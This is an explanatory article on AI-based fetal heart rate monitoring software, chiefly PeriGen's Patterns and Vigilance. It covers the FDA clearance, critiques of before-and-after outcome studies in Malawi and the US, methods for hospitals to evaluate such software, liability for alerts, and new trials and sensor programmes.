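The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared PeriGen's PeriCALM Patterns 3.0 on 10 January 2025. PeriGen used the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. It compared version 3.0 with an older version of Patterns, submitted in 2004, which also used neural networks.

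According to the FDA's clearance documents (2025), Patterns is meant to give qualified clinicians "additional secondary information" from 32 weeks of pregnancy, before or during labour. It marks and summarises the baseline, accelerations, decelerations and contractions. Clinicians are warned to look at the trace themselves, consider all relevant clinical information and not rely on the software's labels alone. The clearance does not cover estimating a baby's risk of acidaemia or advising when to deliver.

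Version 3.0 uses long short-term memory (LSTM) networks to find accelerations, decelerations, the baseline and stretches it can't interpret. An LSTM reads the trace in order and carries a memory from one moment to the next. In the standard design, the memory $c_t$ at time $t$ is

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{c}_t$$

Here $\tilde{c}_t$ is new information from the latest reading. The network calculates $f_t$ and $i_t$, both between 0 and 1, which set how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add. If $f_t$ stays close to 1, the earlier baseline can stay in memory while the heart rate falls, which helps the network detect a deceleration. Patterns still detects contractions by the older version's method.

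PeriGen tested the program on 70 traces, 40 from women at term and 30 from women at 32 to 35 weeks. Three experts set the reference standard by majority vote, and the company compared both the program and obstetricians with it. Twelve of the 16 main measures were the sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value for accelerations and decelerations in each group of women. The other four concerned the baseline.

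Patterns met every criterion, but the FDA's summary doesn't give the sensitivities. The criteria were lenient, with a margin of 15% for accelerations and decelerations. Suppose that means percentage points and the obstetricians found 90% of decelerations. Software that found 76% could then pass if tested on enough traces. GE HealthCare's research algorithm passed a similar test although it missed decelerations more often than the nurses did.

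The test judged Patterns against experts' readings of the trace, so it could not show whether Patterns identifies babies in trouble. Seventy births would also be far too few, because at the Pennsylvania base rate they would include about one baby with a cord pH below 7.05.

Clinicians can check the labels against the trace and delete any that are wrong. In the older version they could also add or change labels, but the FDA's comparison lists only deletion for version 3.0. If deletion is the only edit allowed, a midwife can't mark a deceleration that the software missed.

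GE HealthCare's CareIntellect Perinatal puts the fetal heart rate, contractions and the mother's blood pressure and oxygen level on one timeline. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2022) records its clearance on 23 June 2022 under its earlier name, Mural Perinatal Surveillance. GE's deep learning algorithm for reading traces is separate and still at the research stage.

The FDA classes both Mural and Patterns as perinatal monitoring systems. RegDataLab's *HGM*, a list of recent clearances in that category, also includes fetal monitors from Edan and Philips, so a clearance in this category does not show that a product interprets traces.

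The United States has also cleared the Dawes-Redman program, according to MedPath's *FDA Grants 510(k) Clearance to Dawes-Redman CTG Analysis for Fetal Monitoring*. Its criteria come from more than 100,000 cases, and it can recognise a healthy trace in as little as ten minutes. The clearance is for checks before labour, so it is not evidence that the program works during labour.

A hospital can't assume that a product contains no AI just because it isn't on the FDA's public list of AI devices. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the list is not comprehensive and that the agency finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their summaries and classifications. The agency may issue more guidance, as AI is among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

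### From labels to coloured alerts

HANYS (2024), a set of slides, describes the introduction of PeriGen's PeriWatch Vigilance system at eight NewYork-Presbyterian campuses. The system identifies decelerations, the baseline, variability and contractions, combines them with the mother's vital signs, and displays one of five colours from green to purple. New York City's public hospital system, NYC Health + Hospitals, is spending $2.75 million to install it in 11 hospitals.

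The 70-trace test of Patterns measured only the labels, not the colour, which indicates how worried staff should be. Even if every label were correct, the rule that turns labels into a colour could be too sensitive or not sensitive enough, and staff might respond badly to the colour.

The term "decision support" could cover anything from a convenient display to a prediction of brain injury, so it doesn't establish what a product has been shown to do. AccessGUDID's *PeriWatch Surveillance*, an entry in the American device database, describes another PeriGen product as a system for storing and displaying records that is also a decision support tool.

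*Advancements in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (Lovers, Daumer and colleagues, 2025) names SisPorto and Trium CTG Online as European examples of analysis integrated into central monitoring and patient records. *A randomised clinical trial of intrapartum fetal monitoring with computer analysis*, the protocol for the Omniview-SisPorto trial, argues that alerts should reduce metabolic acidosis by prompting staff to act on changes they would otherwise miss. Neither that trial nor INFANT found a clear benefit from rule-based alerts, and a company that adds a neural network can't assume its product will do better.

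Lovers and colleagues, who include a PeriGen employee, are unsure how American and European regulators will treat "black box" systems, whose reasoning clinicians can't follow. Patterns largely avoids this problem because clinicians can check its labels.

### Fewer deaths at a hospital in Malawi

The most striking results for PeriGen's software come from a health centre in Lilongwe, Malawi. Chiweza, Iwuh and colleagues (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence-augmented fetal monitoring prevent intrapartum stillbirth and neonatal death*, compared the six months before and after the centre introduced Vigilance.

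| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 3,843 | 4,083 |
| Stillbirths during labour | 15 (0.39%) | 1 (0.02%) |
| Deaths in the first week | 29 (0.75%) | 7 (0.17%) |
| Caesareans | 403 (10.5%) | 514 (12.6%) |

The combined death rate fell by 83%. *AI in the Labour Ward* (Ajayi and Nwankwo, 2026) reports 82%, which is the fall in the number of deaths, from 44 to 8. Such a large difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but other things besides the software could have changed.

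The hospital trained staff to use the monitors and recognise abnormal heart rates, and had obstetricians available 24 hours a day to interpret the findings. Chiweza and colleagues note that such cover is uncommon in similar hospitals, but they don't report whether the hospital already had it during the first six months. They also say continuous monitoring is hard to obtain in low-income countries. If most women had intermittent listening before, the comparison measures the effect of introducing CTG as well as that of the software.

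Surgery may have improved too. *Area 25*, from Texas Children's, describes a four-room operating theatre that the American hospital and its partners built at the site, but doesn't give an opening date. The theatre could account for some of the fall in deaths if it opened between the two periods, but not if it was already open. In that case, it would still have helped staff to act on alerts.

The software was available in four of the nine labour rooms and in two antenatal rooms. Eight babies died in the second period, compared with about 47 expected if the death rate had stayed the same. The software alone could explain this difference only if at least 39 of those 47 babies had been in rooms that had it. Staff may have put the highest-risk women in those rooms, but the software would still have had to prevent nearly every death among them.

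The 77% fall in deaths in the first week after birth is also surprisingly large, because many newborn deaths in Malawi result from prematurity or infection, and an alert during labour would prevent few of these. Chiweza and colleagues do not give the causes of death, so the fall could reflect better newborn care, fewer very premature births or an unusually high death rate in the first six months of the study. The hospital introduced the system at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, which makes the two short periods especially hard to compare.

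Better monitoring can also change how staff classify a stillbirth. If nobody checks the heartbeat properly on admission, staff may record a baby who died before the mother arrived as a death in labour. The published figures leave out stillbirths before labour, so they can't show whether some deaths moved from one category to the other.

The caesarean rate rose as well. The second period had 86 more caesareans than the roughly 428 expected at the earlier rate. If these extra operations had prevented all 39 deaths, almost one in two would have saved a baby's life, which is hard to believe given how many false alarms CTG produces. Earlier caesareans for babies who would have been delivered that way anyway could have prevented some deaths without adding to the total, but the hospital already delivered 95% of babies within 30 minutes of deciding to operate.

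These results are a good reason to test the whole package of monitors, software, training and senior doctors, but they don't show how many lives the software saved. PeriGen provided the software and technical support. Chiweza and colleagues call for a trial comparing the technology with ordinary CTG or intermittent listening, only in hospitals where surgery is safe, because it is likely to increase caesareans. Ajayi and Nwankwo recommend that Nigeria start with pilots in busy hospitals and expand only if the evidence supports it.

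### Before-and-after studies elsewhere

The largest American comparison covers 78,459 births over about ten years at MedStar, a hospital group. PeriGen reports that transfers to neonatal intensive care fell by 52%, and that the use of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, assisted ventilation or intubation fell by 54%. The caesarean rate stopped rising even though obesity, diabetes and high blood pressure became more common.

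According to PeriGen's summary, MedStar introduced the software as part of a larger programme of staff training and changes in care, any of which could have improved the results. Transfers had also been rising steadily beforehand, so the comparison began near a peak and some fall was likely anyway. Transfer rates depend on each hospital's admission policy as well as on how sick its babies are. Three of the five authors worked for PeriGen, and the results appeared in *Becker's Hospital Review*, a trade magazine.

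A study compared women at five American hospitals before and after the staged introduction of centralised remote fetal monitoring. Caesareans and instrumental births became less common. Unexpected admissions of term babies to intensive care also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. PeriGen acknowledges this when it quotes the study's conclusion, but on another page it lists the study under a heading that says the system "reduces" these admissions. The evidence is stronger for the fall in caesareans and instrumental births, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that the software caused any of these changes.

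Remote monitoring can also mean extra staff. *OB HUB Remote Electronic Fetal Monitoring* (2022) describes a pilot that combined AI software with nurses whose job was to watch the traces. A nurse who isn't also looking after several women might notice more problems even without the software. A hospital would need a comparison group with the same nurses and ordinary displays to separate the software's effect from that of the staffing.

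Szabo (2025) reports in the *Los Angeles Times* that the caesarean rate at Hoag, a hospital in California, fell from almost 29% to between 24% and 25% after the hospital adopted Vigilance. Donors had given nearly $300,000 for the project, and the hospital began using the software in July 2024, only nine months before the article appeared. There was no comparison hospital, so a campaign to reduce caesareans, a change in the women giving birth or an unusually high starting rate could also explain the fall.

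Other hospitals have used the same design to study related systems. *Reducing primary cesarean delivery rate* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) examined caesareans among first-time mothers in Taiwan before and after a "smart" surveillance system arrived. *Impact of a Real-Time Intrapartum Monitoring Dashboard on Delivery Outcomes* (Gilboa, Gabbai and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler change in Tel Aviv, where a display in each of 16 delivery rooms started showing the traces of every woman in labour. PeriGen's customers may get a similar shared view along with the AI, so even a real improvement could come from more people seeing the trace rather than from the AI.

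### How a hospital could test the software safely

Clearance allows a company to sell its software, but a hospital still needs to know how the software will perform on its own ward. It can find out in stages, starting with a written statement of which women the software is for, who will see its output, and what staff should do when an alert appears. The Patterns clearance sets some limits, such as the minimum of 32 weeks and the requirement to inspect the trace. A ward that acted on a colour alone would be ignoring the FDA's warning. The hospitals in INFANT had no agreed response to an alert, so planning what staff will do is as important as defining what the software is for.

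The next task is to list the ways the software could cause harm and decide how to prevent each one. PeriGen carried out a risk analysis and tested its software and cybersecurity under FDA guidance from 2023, but a manufacturer can't foresee every local problem. A hospital should consider what happens if the monitor picks up the mother's pulse, a wireless sensor shows another baby's heart rate, or the software gives no result because the signal is poor. Ajayi and Nwankwo also list power cuts and slow internet connections, which could leave staff without a system they depend on.

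The hospital can then run the software silently. The software reads live traces from every eligible labour, but staff don't see the results and care continues as usual. INFANT did this in its control group. Silent running shows how often the software fails to produce an output, how many alerts staff would get on each shift and how long before birth the alerts would come. It also partly avoids the treatment paradox, because the alerts can't change the outcomes used to judge them, although staff will still rescue some babies without the alerts.

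A hospital with 5,000 births a year would have 400 unaffected babies within about a month. If the program flagged 22% of them, the margin of error on the false alarm rate would be about 4 percentage points either way. A reasonably precise estimate of sensitivity would take more than a year, even at a hospital of this size. A short silent test can therefore show that a program raises too many alarms, but not that it misses few babies.

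If silent running goes well, the next step is to test whether visible alerts improve care. One option is to switch on the alerts at different hospitals in random order, so that hospitals still waiting provide a comparison over the same months. This accounts for falling background rates better than a before-and-after study, and staff in the comparison hospitals can't learn from alerts they never see. Every hospital should receive the same training and extra staff before the comparison starts, or the trial will again mix the effects of training and staffing with those of the software.

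Such a trial has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in an outcome from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, a trial that randomised individual women would need about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

women in each group. In INFANT, 1.9% of babies had a pH below 7.05. Detecting a reduction of a quarter would take about 11,400 women in each group, all with a cord pH result. Randomising whole hospitals usually requires more, because births at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. The trial should count caesareans and instrumental births too, since alerts could reduce acidaemia by increasing surgery.

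Hospitals need to keep checking the software once it is in routine use. Ajayi and Nwankwo recommend tracking deaths, how quickly staff escalate concerns, the time from deciding to operate to the first incision, false alarms and alert fatigue. An audit of alerts alone would leave out the babies the software failed to flag, so hospitals should also review every baby with severe acidaemia or encephalopathy. They should record which version of the software was running and what staff did after each alert.

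American rules cover part of this work. In its letter to PeriGen, the FDA requires the company to report adverse events linked to the device, correct faults and document design changes. It also refers the company to guidance on when a software change needs a new clearance. An update that doesn't need clearance could still alter the number of alerts on a ward, so a hospital has good reason to run the new version silently before switching over.

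Hospitals may find it hard to pool what they learn. Lovers and colleagues say that hospitals may withhold records of serious injuries because of possible lawsuits, and that manufacturers often store traces in formats outsiders can't read. As far as they know, Denmark is the only country with a central store of raw CTG data that researchers can link to outcomes. They suggest training algorithms within each hospital and sharing only the results. They also hope the European Union's Medical Device Regulation will encourage companies and researchers to work together on larger data sets.

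### Who answers for an alert

The FDA's warning leaves the clinical decision with the clinician. A midwife is still expected to check the trace for decelerations that Patterns has missed, and to notice any it has marked wrongly before anyone operates. The manufacturer remains responsible for the design, for truthful labelling and for dealing with faults. The courts would separately decide who has to pay compensation after an injury.

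Ignoring an alert could be hard to defend, because the system may keep a record of the warning. *OB HUB Remote Electronic Fetal Monitoring* cites data from one American insurer in which 40% of obstetric claims alleged mismanagement of labour, including failure to respond to the trace. Doctors who fear such a claim might operate after an alert they believe to be false. Relying on the software's reassurance might be no easier to defend, as one obstetrician told Dlugatch and colleagues.

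PeriGen sells a tool called LaborWatch, which it says notifies hospital leaders chosen in advance if staff haven't resolved an abnormal finding within a set time. This could help when a junior midwife can't get a doctor to attend, and many of the failures in INFANT happened after staff had recognised a problem. But it also sends false alarms to more people. A hospital would need to let clinicians close an alert with a brief reason, so that a considered decision to wait doesn't look like neglect. Ajayi and Nwankwo call for escalation rules and accountability to be explicit from the start.

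### Trials under way and new sensors

According to Syfrah (2026), a website that reproduces trial registry entries, the ORACLE-AI trial (NCT07430358) tests a machine learning dashboard used during labour to estimate the probability of an unplanned caesarean. The trial does not test whether AI can detect a baby short of oxygen. The dashboard uses information from admission, cervical examinations, contractions and labels taken from the CTG, and updates its estimate every five to seven minutes. Doctors see a percentage, its trend and a confidence interval, but receive no automatic alerts or recommendations.

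The team plans to randomise 400 first-time mothers at Hadassah's Mount Scopus hospital in Jerusalem to care with or without the dashboard. The main aim is to show that the dashboard does not lead to appreciably more unplanned caesareans. When the team last updated the registry entry in February, it listed the trial as not yet recruiting. They planned to start in March 2026 and expected the main results to be complete by the end of December.

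With 200 women in each group and a caesarean rate of 20%, the margin of error for the difference would be about 8 percentage points, so the trial could miss a modest rise or fall. At INFANT's rate, each group would include only about four babies with a pH below 7.05, far too few to show an effect on acidaemia. The prediction could also influence the outcome, because a doctor who sees a high probability of caesarean may give up on a vaginal birth sooner. One of the trial's other measures, the time from the first sign of trouble to the start of surgery, may help to show whether this happens.

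A larger American programme, Making Obstetrics Care Smart, is based on the view that the CTG signal itself is inadequate. The federal Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is running the four-year, $90.7 million programme. Its manager, Kate Arnold, is an obstetrician who often had to tell patients that she couldn't interpret their traces with certainty. According to Health Data Management's *ARPA-H plans to start combining new fetal monitoring signals in June 2027* (2026), several teams are developing different ways to measure the baby's condition. From June 2027, ARPA-H plans to test how to combine the new signals into a single result for the delivery team.

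Dartmouth (2026) describes one of the eight teams, HARMONI, which has a first-year contract worth up to $5 million. The mother will wear an abdominal belt that records contractions and uses ultrasound to follow the baby's heartbeat and movement. A sensor on her ear will track her vital signs. Recording both mother and baby could make it easier to tell their heartbeats apart. An AI program will analyse the data from the belt and the ear sensor together.

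Tam Vu, who leads HARMONI, wants it to give one consistent answer where two clinicians might now disagree. A consistent answer can still be wrong, so the team will need to compare HARMONI's answers with the babies' condition at birth and afterwards. HARMONI is also meant to identify the likely cause of a problem and suggest what to do next. Comparing its output with expert labels won't be enough to test that advice, because a correct diagnosis could still lead to a treatment that doesn't help.
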